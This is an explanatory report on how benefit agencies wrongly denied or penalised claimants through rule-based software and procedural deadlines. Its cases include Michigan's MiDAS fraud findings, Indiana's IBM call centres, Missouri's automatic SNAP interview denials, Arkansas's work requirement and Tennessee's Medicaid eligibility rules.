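Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the lawsuit is named, collected benefits from January to June 2013. Her former employer protested that she had quit. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it. She did not respond. In May 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $35,475, made up of $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. Reviewers overturned the finding in February 2017, after she had gone through bankruptcy. Her claim that she lacked notice was weakened by evidence that someone had checked her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and by her admission that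 she regularly deleted the agency's emails.

### How averaged wages made honest claims look false

Michigan claimants report their earnings weekly, but employers report wages quarterly. To compare the two, the agency asked employers to break the quarter's wages down into 13 weekly amounts. If an employer did not, MiDAS divided the quarter's wages equally among the weeks, a method known as income spreading.

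Suppose a woman is out of work for the first ten weeks of a quarter. She claims benefits and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $1,300 in each of the last three weeks. Her employer correctly reports $3,900 for the quarter, and MiDAS divides that by 13 to get $300 a week.

| Weeks | Actual weekly earnings | What she reported | MiDAS's weekly figure |
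|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
| 11 to 13 | $1,300 | No claim | $300 |

All ten of her honest reports look false. Checking the total would not expose the mistake, because 13 weeks at $300 still comes to $3,900. The method also worked against people who found jobs. If she had stayed unemployed all quarter, she would have had no wages to spread across the weeks.

Khadija Cole, another of the five plaintiffs, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. The agency put her overpayment at $362 for each of those 13 weeks, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of $18,824. Averaging would produce identical weekly figures, but so could a fixed salary. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her case doesn't show that the formula accused an innocent person.

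The agency defended MiDAS by blaming employers for inaccurate information. In WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*, a representative said there was "nothing wrong with the system" and that federal rules on timeliness meant the agency could not wait forever for a reply. Some employers no doubt sent wrong figures, but in the example above, the employer's figure is right, and the error comes from converting it into weekly amounts that nobody had reported. Lawson accepted that an agency might use averages when it investigates an overpayment, but he objected to findings of fraud based only on them.

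### What the state found when it reviewed the cases

The best-known figure about MiDAS is an error rate of 93%, from a review that the agency carried out with the U.S. Department of Labor in 2016. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraudulent, and the agency had re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) described the 93% as the error rate where the computer system had made the determination. MiDAS had also identified the cases still to be reviewed, but in those cases staff had later become involved and contacted the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

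In August 2017, the state finished reviewing 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed. It left out another 4,955 that appeals had already resolved. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave separate results for cases the computer resolved and cases it passed to an investigator.

| Review | Type of case | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
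|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| August 2017 | Resolved by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 | Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% and 85% figures are compatible if, as seems likely, the 40,195 cases include the 22,427 from the year before. Reviewers would then have reversed about 34,200 computer findings in all, including 20,965 in 2016. That leaves roughly 13,200 reversals among the other 17,800 cases, or 74%. If so, the 93% rate is accurate for the cases the agency reviewed first but too high for MiDAS as a whole. Across both groups in the August review, the reversal rate was about 70%.

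Officials and courts have sometimes confused these numbers. The agency's director, Dale (2023), wrote to the state's Office of the Auditor General that the system had a 93% error rate. A summary on the legal site Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) page attributes the review to the Michigan Auditor General. The auditor produced a similar number for a different group, finding that the computer had been wrong in more than 90% of the cases that people appealed, according to WDET's *Levin*. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so that figure is weak evidence of the error rate in cases that weren't appealed.

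The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and the cases that reached them may have involved stronger evidence. For instance, a claimant who replied gave staff something to look into, while one who did not reply could immediately receive a default finding. The difference between the 85% and 44% error rates therefore does not establish that human investigators cut the error rate in half.

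According to the district court, the reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to respond. This rule raised the reversal rate for computer findings. It was reasonable, because silence is not evidence of intent, but it means that many reversals reflect a decision about what counts as proof, and the reviewers may have learned nothing new about the claimant. The 15% of computer findings that the reviewers did not overturn must have rested on something else, such as an answer on the form.

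A reversal does not prove that the person was eligible, so not every reversal counts as a wrongful denial. In most of the reversed cases, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency concluded that people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. These people should never have faced a fourfold penalty, but they might still have owed the original sum.

More detail is available for the cases with some staff involvement. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, as it reported in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It gave these reasons for the reversals:

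- averaged quarterly wages (72%)
- new information from the claimant (15%)
- information that had reached the agency after the original decision (7.5%)
- no overpayment in the first place (5%)
- cases that the state's hearing office had sent back (0.5%)

The agency reversed findings that relied on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often did not do. In many of those cases, nobody established whether the claimant had worked in the disputed weeks. Some of these claimants may have been paid correctly, so the 5% is best read as a minimum for the share with no overpayment.

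These figures also suggest that investigators did not do better because they had worked from the same averaged wages as the software, and a person who starts from a wrong figure can easily reach the same wrong result. The comparison is imperfect, but the agency eventually rejected more than two in five of the findings it had referred to an investigator.

### Which findings counted as automatic

The state's estimates of how many findings were automatic differ widely. Of the 62,784 cases in the August 2017 review, the computer had resolved 40,195, or 64%. But the agency also estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud determinations from the same period, or about 10,000, potentially resulted from "auto-adjudication" as the plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit had used the term.

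The gap probably comes from different views of how much human involvement removes a case from the category. Staff sometimes opened a case, typed in a claimant's answers, or recorded that no reply had come. MiDAS might then apply the logic tree and issue the finding. Such a case had "some level of staff involvement", but no employee had weighed the evidence of intent.

The case of Hyon Pak, another plaintiff, is hard to classify as automated or human-reviewed. He had answered fraud questionnaires by hand in 2012, before MiDAS existed, but did not reply to two later ones, which he took for duplicates. In December 2014 a staff member entered his old answers into MiDAS and opened the cases. About four hours later, the cases went from pending adjudication to closed, and his file lists "batch" rather than a staff member for that step. One agency employee testified that she saw no evidence of auto-adjudication,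 and another swore that she had adjudicated the cases herself. Michelle Davison's file, by contrast, had staff names beside nearly every stage, and an examiner swore that he had decided her case and that his manager had approved it.

Even when an employee made the determination, the employee could be applying the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud if the questionnaire had not come back. The audit log would then show a person's name, even though the agency had settled the outcome in advance.

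CSG had instead proposed that MiDAS recommend a decision for an examiner to review. An examiner who disagreed would have had to send the case to a manager for approval. This would have given staff a chance to stop a bad finding, but disagreeing would have taken more work than agreeing.

FAST and CSG argued in court that auto-adjudication was a "myth" and that MiDAS used no artificial intelligence. In the district court's opinion on their motions, Lawson agreed that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" but thought the companies had missed the point, because the plaintiffs were complaining about rigid rules that produced the same result whether software or staff applied them.

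This broad view of automation did not help the plaintiffs sue as a group. They wanted to represent everyone whose fraud determination had involved MiDAS in any way. The court put that at 67,740 individuals, although the state's totals suggest that these were cases and that they concerned 49,910 people. Lawson found strong evidence that the system's procedures failed "rudimentary due process requirements", but he refused to certify the class because its members had suffered from different faults. Some had found the notices confusing, while others had never received them. Only some had lost out because their wages were averaged, and the amount of human input varied from case to case.

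Human involvement was one obstacle, but the most important question for Lawson was whether each person had actually known of the accusation, which a court would have to decide individually. He thought that people found guilty solely because they had not returned the questionnaire might have made a workable class. But the named plaintiffs were poorly placed to represent them, partly because three had gone into bankruptcy without listing the lawsuit as an asset.

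### Federal objections and the *Zynda* settlement

The state's tender called for software able to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021). Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees to find fraud, but the agency did not follow his advice.

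Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in 2014, switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, an official at the U.S. Department of Labor warned her that an automated system was not allowed to determine fraud. She replied that her staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit. Lawson later pointed out that Michigan law required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and he did not think that software could count as a representative.

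In November 2015 the Department of Labor formally found that Michigan had violated the Social Security Act. Its objections covered most of the process:

- The agency found intent without having staff assess the claimant's credibility.
- It sometimes based overpayments on averaged wages.
- The questionnaire gave claimants few ways to explain themselves.
- The forms did not clearly state what the agency suspected or why.
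- The agency did not monitor undeliverable email or systematically check whether people had opened their accounts.

Federal officials also told the state to reopen old cases. A Michigan statute restricted re-examining fraud findings, but the officials said the statute did not apply because the state was not complying with federal law when it made the findings, according to WDET.

Several claimants, a union and a legal non-profit, the Sugar Law Center, sued state officials in April 2015. In *Zynda v. Arwood* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan allowed part of their case to proceed. The state settled in February 2017. Besides reviewing past cases, it agreed to continue several practices it had adopted since 2015, which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency listed in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud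 cases* (2017). Staff would investigate to federal standards, attribute wages to particular weeks, and send fraud determinations by post as well as email. The agency would also not collect a debt while an appeal was pending. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer had identified.

Putting staff in charge did not satisfy David Blanchard, a lawyer for the *Zynda* plaintiffs. He told Metro Times before the settlement that the agency was still following many of the same abusive standards and was now "administering that through individuals". The high reversal rate in cases that investigators handled lends his complaint some support, though those cases date from before the change.

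### Compensation and the *Cahoo* rulings

The *Zynda* settlement gave people a new decision but no damages. The *Cahoo* plaintiffs sought damages from the contractors and from agency officials personally. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects public employees from such suits unless they violated a right that was already clearly established.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit initially ruled for the plaintiffs on their due process claim. It held that people had a clearly established right to notice and a hearing before the state took their property, and that using new technology made no difference. It dismissed the claims of unequal treatment and unlawful seizure. At that stage, the court had to assume that the complaint was true, including its allegation that no human took part in the findings. The plaintiffs later abandoned the position that the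 agency had hardly ever used human review, and argued instead that the review was cursory.

By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained, and the evidence showed that none of them had been receiving benefits when the agency accused them. They lost money months or years later, through seized tax refunds, garnished wages or the refusal of new claims. The Sixth Circuit granted immunity to Moffett-Massey and Geskey by two votes to one, because no earlier decision had clearly established that the forms and appeals were inadequate in those circumstances. It did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

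The judges disagreed about when the state had deprived these claimants of property. The majority thought it did so when it collected the money, so the notices and the chance to appeal had come beforehand, as due process requires. Batchelder thought it did so when the agency issued the finding, which disqualified the claimant and imposed the penalty. In her view, the only process beforehand was the questionnaire. Her reading fits the wording of the notices better, although the majority stressed that a finding became final only after 30 days.

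In the majority opinion, Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" and wrote that it made no sense to spread income or to let a computer decide questions of intent. But he wrote that the court would have ruled the same way if employees had run every step. Claims against the two contractors were still pending at that point.

Claimants did better in state court, where Michigan's Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement in late January 2024 in *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action dating from 2015. According to Carr, the settlement covered about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. The state had already repaid money it had wrongly collected, and after the 2017 review it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The settlement was meant to compensate for further damage. Some claimants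 had lost homes or cars, or could no longer get a mortgage or sign a lease. In December 2023, Dale wrote that the agency was working with the consulting firm Deloitte on a $78 million system to replace MiDAS.

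## Denials for missed paperwork, interviews and deadlines

In most benefit programmes, a claimant who misses the deadline to provide a payslip or complete an interview receives a procedural denial but is not accused of fraud. Michigan, however, treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. Procedural denials are common. In 2023 Missouri refused almost 60,000 food-aid applications and renewals because the household had not completed an interview, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's ruling in *Holmes et al v. Knodell*.

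### From a lost fax to a closed case

Once an agency registers a SNAP application, it has 30 days to decide, and it sets earlier deadlines for the interview and the documents. The case record typically has a field for each requirement, such as "interview completed" or "income verified", and someone has to update that field by the deadline. If no one does, the application receives a procedural denial, either when software closes the case or when a worker closes it from a list of overdue cases.

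Suppose an applicant faxes a payslip on day 20, but it joins a queue of several thousand images and a clerk doesn't open it until day 34. On day 30 the income field is still blank, so the applicant gets a letter denying benefits for "failure to verify income." The field would also be blank if the applicant had sent nothing. Phone interviews can fail in the same way. An applicant may call nine times without getting through, and the case record will show only that no interview took place, even if the phone system logged every call.

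The applicant can appeal, and a fax receipt showing that the paperwork was sent helps. The applicant can instead apply again, but the processing period starts over, and the household normally gets no food aid for the time before the new application.

The economists Homonoff and Somerville studied SNAP households that had to attend an interview to renew their benefits. Households with interview dates later in the month had less time to reschedule a missed interview, and they were over 20% less likely to renew than those with earlier dates. The interview date has no bearing on whether a household qualifies, so this gap is good evidence that deadlines remove eligible people. Households that failed to renew because of a late date lost an average of $600 in benefits over the following year. Many soon returned to SNAP, but a quarter stayed off for more than a year.

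States reply that applicants are responsible for proving their claims and that an agency cannot pay people whose income it has not checked. That is reasonable if applicants had a fair chance to supply the proof. Courts in Indiana and Missouri had to decide whether applicants had that chance.

### Indiana's call centres and "failure to cooperate"

In 2006 Governor Mitch Daniels announced that Indiana would modernise a welfare system that he called "plagued by high error rates, fraud, wasted dollars". State officials worried that personal relationships between caseworkers and recipients made fraud easier. In one case, a caseworker had colluded with members of a church to take $62,000 in food stamps and cash aid. That December the state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion to help process applications and renewals for SNAP, TANF and Medicaid, according to *Certification and Recertification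 in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023).

About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. Before the change, each family had a local caseworker who guided it through the whole application. Afterwards, software put tasks into a shared queue, and applicants reached a different operator each time they called. IBM also wanted all records to be electronic, so people had to resubmit documents that the agency already held on paper.

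The call centres soon fell behind, and tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. The number of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007, two months after the launch, to nearly 283,000 by early 2009, according to figures that Wu and Meyer take from *Automating Inequality*, a 2018 book by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. The ACLU, the civil-liberties group that represented applicants in court, said that the agency could ask for as many as 20 to 30 documents and would reject the application if even one was missing. With a backlog that large, a document could be missing from the file because nobody had scanned it or attached it to the case.

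The standard reason for these denials was "failure to cooperate". One woman with terminal cancer missed her renewal interview because she was in the hospital. She called to explain, but the agency still ended her benefits, according to the state's complaint against IBM, which Wu and Meyer cite.

The new system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008. The state halted the expansion in January 2009 and ended its contract with IBM that December. It then moved to a hybrid system with local offices and more face-to-face contact. The state and IBM sued each other, and the Indiana Supreme Court held that IBM had breached the contract, according to WFIU and WTIU's *Indiana Supreme Court Rules In IBM Welfare Case* (2019).

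#### Who issued the denials

The records do not establish that software issued Indiana's denials, although people often describe the system as automated. IBM's staff processed the cases, but the state kept authority over final eligibility decisions. Wu and Meyer report that call-centre workers who were far behind sometimes recommended denying an application early to make their work look more timely. A recommendation implies that somebody else made the decision, but a state employee who relied on the scanned file could not have seen a payslip still in the backlog.

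*Perdue v. Gargano* (Dickson, 2012), an Indiana Supreme Court case, describes a process in which the agency's computer scheduled the interview and a caseworker conducted it. The caseworker marked on a form which documents the applicant had to send, and the agency denied the application if they did not arrive in time. Justice Brent Dickson's opinion does not specify whether a worker or the software issued the denial.

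#### How many people lost benefits

Eubanks reports that Indiana denied more than a million applications between 2006 and 2008, 54% more than in the previous three years. These figures cover denials for every reason across the whole state. They also include almost two years before the first county switched to IBM's system, and the start of a recession that would have brought in more applications. They therefore don't establish how much of the increase the system caused.

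Wu and Meyer offer better evidence because they could compare the 59 counties that got the system with 31 that did not. They tracked enrolment using state records on nearly three million recipients, and left out the two most populous counties, which were too unlike the rest. SNAP enrolment in the two groups had followed very similar trends for 18 years before the change, so the trends would plausibly have stayed similar without it. A year after the change, enrolment in all three programmes had fallen in the automated counties relative to the others.

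| Programme | How often recipients renewed | Still enrolled a year after joining | Effect on enrolment after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | Every 6 months, and reported all income changes | 30% | −24% |
| SNAP | Every 6 to 12 months | 52% | −15% |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 76% | −4% |

The number of people joining fell by similar proportions in all three programmes. The programmes differed mainly in how many people left, and Wu and Meyer attribute much of that difference to the burden of renewal. A family on TANF had to deal with the call centre far more often than a family on Medicaid, so it had more chances to miss something.

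The decline in enrolment may overstate how many eligible people were denied benefits. Caseworkers under the old system may have approved some people who did not qualify, so part of the decline could be a correction. Other people may have given up before applying, without ever being denied. But people who lost benefits at renewal because of the new system tended to be poorer and less educated than other recipients, and were more often disabled. This suggests that the system was not mainly removing people who did not need help. The people it kept from enrolling tended to be better off.

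Four years after the state scrapped the system, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% lower than in the others.

#### What the court decided

In *Perdue*, applicants challenged both the denial notices and the denials themselves. Each notice contained a code and a stock sentence, such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income", and did not name the missing document. The state argued that applicants already had the details because the agency had sent them the form listing what it needed. Dickson rejected this argument because the form came before the decision and could at best help applicants guess the reason. Someone who had sent seven documents and believed that was all of them could not tell from the code which one the agency thought was missing. The court held that the notices violated due process.

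The court ruled for the state on the denials themselves, holding that an agency could deny food aid to a household that failed to cooperate. The applicants had argued for a stricter test, under which federal law allowed a denial only if the household refused to cooperate. Declining to be interviewed would count as a refusal, but just missing an interview would not.

But the federal rules that Dickson relied on also limit the state's defence. A delay counts as the household's fault only if the agency has done everything it must do to help. Even then, on day 30 the agency may either deny the application or send a notice that it is still pending. So federal law permitted Indiana to close such cases but did not require it to.

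The named plaintiff, Sheila Perdue, had severe hearing loss and could not follow her phone interview. The interviewer told her she could not be interviewed in person. She took her papers to a help centre, but nobody there helped her fill in the forms, and the state later ended her SNAP and Medicaid. The court held that the agency had to make reasonable accommodations for her disability, though it did not have to assign her a caseworker.

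### Missouri's interview line

Missouri's eligibility system "automatically denies applications if an interview has not been completed within 30 days", according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri. It does so even if the applicant tried to get an interview and the agency did not make one available. This is auto-adjudication, because software issues the denial without anyone deciding the case.

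Agencies normally schedule SNAP interviews. Missouri had a federal waiver that let it tell applicants to call in instead, within five days of applying. Applicants who didn't call in that time got a second notice warning that they had until day 30. In return, the waiver required the state to try calling applicants on the first day and, if necessary, for four more days. But an automatic dialler made only one call for an ordinary application and at most two for an urgent one. If the person who answered pressed 2 to say they had no time to talk, the dialler never called about that application again.

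Everyone else had to reach the call centre. In July 2023 the average wait was more than 50 minutes, and the phone system turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line. Nearly a third of the callers who got into the queue hung up before anyone answered. The department had between 200 and 300 call-centre staff, who also handled other work. It had calculated that it would need about 400 working only on interview calls to meet the private-sector standard of answering 80% of calls within two minutes.

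When the queue was over its limit, the software ended a call if the current time plus the estimated wait plus two hours was later than closing time. With an estimated wait of two hours and a 6 p.m. closing time, it would reject anyone who rang after 2 p.m. In the first half of 2023, the call centre routinely started turning callers away by 2 p.m. Callers could book an appointment only once they were in the queue, so those who were turned away, and most needed that option, never heard about it. The whole state had 15 phone appointments an hour, which SNAP applicants shared with everyone else who had business with the department.

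Mary Holmes, who had throat cancer and a chronic lung disease, applied in January 2022. She paid a relative to drive her to an office, where staff refused to interview her. When she called on 13 January, 472 people were ahead of her, and she waited two hours without reaching anyone. The next day, 692 people were ahead of her. The department denied her application in February because she had not completed an interview. It did not dispute in court that she had been eligible, so the denial was wrongful. She began receiving benefits only after she sued, and the federal appeals court gives the approval date as March 2023. KCUR (2025) reported that other plaintiffs used up prepaid phone minutes while on hold.

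Early in the lawsuit, the judge suggested that the applicants' lawyers tell the state's lawyers about people who could not get an interview. The applicants' lawyers passed on just over three dozen names, and the department promptly interviewed those people. So staff could step in before or after a denial, but nothing in the ordinary process prompted them to.

#### How many denials were for a missed interview

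The usual estimate is that about half of Missouri's SNAP denials were for a missed interview. Some accounts instead report this as a share of applications, which is a much larger claim, and the district court used both versions for 2023. NCLEJ's *Federal Court Orders Missouri to Take Remedial Action to Improve SNAP Program* (2025), a press release from the legal non-profit that represented the applicants, put the figure at 48.22% "of SNAP applications". A later release, NCLEJ's *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction*, gave 37% of denied applications for September 2025. If both figures are shares of denials, the problem had eased somewhat but was still large.

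None of these figures shows what share of denials were wrongful. Some applicants will have found a job, lost interest or learned they earned too much. The software did not distinguish them from people like Holmes, and the agency did not know which of them qualified because nobody had interviewed either group.

#### The ruling and the appeal

In May 2024, Judge Douglas Harpool ruled that the state had violated federal SNAP law, due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Applying the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, he reasoned that the loss of food aid is severe and that the risk of error was high, because the state had denied eligible people who had no realistic chance of an interview. He considered it arbitrary to deny every application without an interview on day 30, regardless of what the applicant had done. He was not persuaded that the state lacked the money to fix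 the problem, since the federal government paid for all the benefits and at least half of the administrative costs, and the state had been cutting taxes.

A year later, he found that little had improved. The average wait in March 2025 was still almost 50 minutes, according to NCLEJ. He ordered the state to stop denying people who had made reasonable attempts to be interviewed, keep waits under 20 minutes for 90% of callers, and reduce denials for missed interviews to no more than 20% of all applications. The last target may have been weaker than it sounded, because a state that denied 400 of every 1,000 applications would meet it even if half of those denials were for missed interviews.

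Missouri appealed. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the case arose in a "very fluid, dynamic situation", when offices were reopening after the pandemic and many workers did not want to return, according to Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit*. The state also argued that all three individual plaintiffs now had their benefits, and that the judge had in effect treated the lawsuit as a class action without following the rules for one. The Pitch's *‘Broken system’* reported that the state had said outside court that waits were shorter for applicants who answered the automatic call, though this does not help people who miss the only call they get.

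In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Missouri, upheld part of Harpool's ruling, reversed part of it, cancelled his orders to the state, and sent the case back to him. Shepherd's opinion in *Holmes v. Bax* (2026) removed the advocacy group Empower Missouri from the case because money spent opposing a policy does not count as an injury. But it held that Holmes and another applicant, Denise Davis, could bring their due process claims because they were going without food aid when they sued. Shepherd still described the denial on day 30 as automatic.

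Harpool's remedies addressed both causes of these denials, a staff shortage and a default that closed the case. With more staff, fewer cases would reach day 30 without an interview. Changing only the default would prevent the denial but leave the household waiting, possibly for weeks, without food aid. An applicant needs both changes to get a timely decision.

#### New paperwork since October 2026

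On 1 October 2026 Missouri began asking SNAP households for documents to prove certain expenses, some of which federal law does not require them to prove. The state says it wants to reduce payment errors before it has to start sharing the cost of benefits, according to KCUR's *More Missourians need SNAP benefits* (2026). Missouri's preliminary payment error rate is just under 6%, the level at which states begin to pay, so a small increase could be expensive.

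That month the state received nearly 46,000 applications, about 6% more than a year earlier, and approved about 24,000, roughly 20% fewer. Christine Woody of Empower Missouri blames the additional paperwork, though this is not yet proven. The state also rejected fewer applications than the year before and processed about 9,300 fewer in total. The immediate cause of the drop in approvals seems to be that staff processed fewer cases, perhaps because each one now involved more documents. The outcome of the unprocessed applications will matter more, because some could become procedural denials in later months if they reach their deadlines with a document or an interview missing.

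### Arkansas's work-reporting rule

Missed paperwork can also make people who met a rule appear to have broken it. In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to end Medicaid coverage for people who did not report enough work. The rule applied at first to adults aged 30 to 49 who had gained coverage through the Affordable Care Act. Unless they were exempt, they had to complete 80 hours a month of work or other approved activities, such as job training or volunteering, and report the hours to the state.

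For the first six months, people subject to Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement could report their hours only through a website. Anyone who did not meet the requirement in three months of a calendar year lost coverage for the rest of that year. A person who worked full-time but did not log the hours was treated the same as someone who did not work. About 18,000 people had lost coverage by the end of 2018, and a federal judge stopped the work requirement in March 2019.

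In a 2019 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults by phone in Arkansas and three comparison states to assess Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement. They found that more than 95% of the people the requirement targeted already met it or should have been exempt. A third of the targeted group had heard nothing about it. The uninsured rate rose in the targeted age group, and employment did not change significantly.

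The 95% figure describes everyone the rule targeted. The share of people wrongly removed could be lower, since those who did not work were presumably more likely to lose coverage, but the figures still give a rough minimum. The 18,000 people removed were almost a quarter of those subject to the rule. If only 5% of those subject to the rule had broken it, they could account for at most about a fifth of the removals, even if the state caught every one of them. The other four-fifths would have been people who met the rule or were exempt. This estimate is approximate because it relies on what people told interviewers about their own work and health, and it combines a survey with a count made over a different period.

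State officials defended the rule as a fair condition for receiving coverage and suggested that many of those who left had found jobs or other insurance, which was probably true of some. Neither the count of removals nor a survey of enrollees can show whether software or a worker closed each case. Review by a worker would have offered little protection if the worker could see only that nobody had reported any hours.

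### Medicaid renewals after the pandemic and from 2027

During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra Medicaid money on condition that they not end people's coverage. That protection expired at the end of March 2023, and states then had to check the eligibility of almost everyone on the programme. More than 25 million people lost coverage over the next year and a half, and KFF counted 69% of those terminations as procedural. A few resulted from a coding error in automatic renewal that federal officials discovered in 2023. In most cases, the state sent a form and did not record a reply.

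As with the figures for 2026, it is hard to know how many of these people still qualified. In a KFF survey in early 2024, almost half of the adults who had lost Medicaid were back on it, which suggests that many had stayed eligible or soon became eligible again. Just under a quarter were uninsured. The national totals do not show how often a worker reviewed a case before coverage ended.

From January 2027, most adults covered through the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion must renew every six months instead of every twelve. CMS's *Implementation of “Eligibility Redeterminations”* (2026), a letter to state Medicaid directors, explains how this will work. The renewal steps do not change, so the state must still try automatic renewal before it sends a form. It must fill in the form with the details it has and allow at least 30 days for a reply. Before ending coverage, it must also check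 whether the person qualifies on any other basis. Some American Indians and Alaska Natives will keep annual renewals, as will people in other Medicaid groups.

The letter gives the example of David, who applies on 5 June 2027. His coverage runs from 1 June to 30 November. His state starts each renewal about 90 days before coverage ends, so it begins checking his eligibility again on 1 September, when he has had Medicaid for only three months.

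Renewing twice as often roughly doubles the number of chances to lose coverage over a missed form. Suppose that 5% of eligible people fail to complete each renewal. Out of 1,000 people, one renewal a year would remove 50, and two would remove 97 or 98, unless some of the first 50 had returned before the second renewal. In Indiana, likewise, the programmes with the most frequent renewals lost the largest share of their enrollees.

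Many of the same adults will also have to show 80 hours a month of work, training, study or community service, or prove that they are exempt. Exempt groups include medically frail people and parents of children aged 13 or under. States will have to check compliance when someone applies and at each renewal, and they may check more often. The federal rule differs from Arkansas's in ways that should reduce wrongful denials. It does not itself require monthly reports, and states must use available data, such as payroll records, before they ask for proof. Someone who appears not to comply gets 30 days to show otherwise.

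How much this helps will depend on how many people the data cover. A wage database will probably include an employee of a large company, but not a house cleaner with six private clients or someone who cares for a sick parent. Missouri's experience with SNAP work requirements suggests that this will be a problem. Woody told The Beacon, in the story that KCUR republished, that gig workers there were struggling to find any paperwork to prove that they worked.

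Georgia offers an early indication of how requiring proof of work up front affects enrolment. In July 2023 it opened Medicaid to poor adults who could document 80 hours a month. The state had projected about 25,000 enrollees in the first year but had only a little over 4,000. Some people may never have completed an application, and they would not be counted in terminations because they had no coverage to lose. Low enrolment could also mean that fewer people than expected met the rule or knew about the programme.

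CMS assigns renewal duties to the state as a whole, so a worker or a program could carry out many of the steps. As in Missouri, much will depend on what each state's eligibility system does when a deadline arrives and a field is still blank.

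## Eligibility rules coded wrongly

A state can have every document it needs and still deny an eligible person because its software applies the wrong rule or reads the wrong field. Sending another payslip doesn't help. Everyone in the same position gets the same wrong result until someone notices the pattern and fixes the software.

### How a rules engine works through the categories

Medicaid has many overlapping eligibility categories, including more than 40 in Tennessee. An applicant must fit at least one and meet its financial limits. Tennessee checks the category with the fullest benefits first, according to Hagan (2020), in *Declaration of Kimberly Hagan in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motions for Class Certification*. Hagan oversees eligibility at TennCare, the state's Medicaid agency, and made the declaration in a lawsuit over the agency's eligibility system.

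Software can approve someone on the basis of a single eligibility test, but a denial is correct only if the software has run every test that might apply, on accurate data. If a test is missing, it does little harm to people who also qualify in another category, but the software denies everyone who qualifies only through that test.

The tests that caused the most trouble in Tennessee concern Supplemental Security Income (SSI), federal cash aid for poor people who are elderly, blind or disabled. Anyone in Tennessee who receives SSI gets Medicaid automatically. Some people lose SSI only because another Social Security payment starts or rises. Congress protected three groups of them by telling states to ignore some or all of that other payment:

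- **Disabled Adult Child:** people who became disabled before 22 and lost SSI because of Social Security benefits based on a parent's work. The state ignores those benefits.
- **Pickle**, named after an amendment of 1976: people who once received SSI and Social Security in the same month. The state ignores only the cost-of-living increases since they lost SSI.
- **Widow/Widower:** disabled widowed people between 50 and 65 who lost SSI. The state ignores the widow's or widower's benefits that put them over the limit.

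A hypothetical 40-year-old man, disabled since birth, receives $1,100 a month on his late father's Social Security record, including $60 from cost-of-living increases since he lost SSI. The income limit is $914. The Social Security Administration marks possible Disabled Adult Child cases in the data it sends to states, and the software needs that marker to run the right test.

| Test | Income counted | Result with the marker | Result without the marker |
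|---|---|---|---|
| Receives SSI now | Not relevant | No | No |
| Disabled Adult Child | $0 | Eligible | Test not run |
| Pickle | $1,040 | Not needed | Over the limit |
| Outcome | | Approved | Denied for excess income |

Nothing about the denial looks odd, because the man's income really is above $914.

### What a caseworker can see and change

When a caseworker correctly enters $1,100, the result on the screen is consistent with that figure. To find the mistake, the caseworker would have to know that an unusual category covers this man and then look elsewhere for the marker. Tennessee staff had to look for such markers in the underlying Social Security data and did not do so consistently, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024).

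The categories are also rare. About 22,700 of TennCare's 1.5 million members belonged to the three groups in May 2020, so many caseworkers would seldom have handled such a case. Hagan called Pickle one of the easiest categories for a worker to overlook. The state programmed a reminder to check for it, and from July 2019 workers had to deal with the reminder before they could finish a case. But checking someone for Pickle once could stop the software from issuing another reminder, even if that person applied again.

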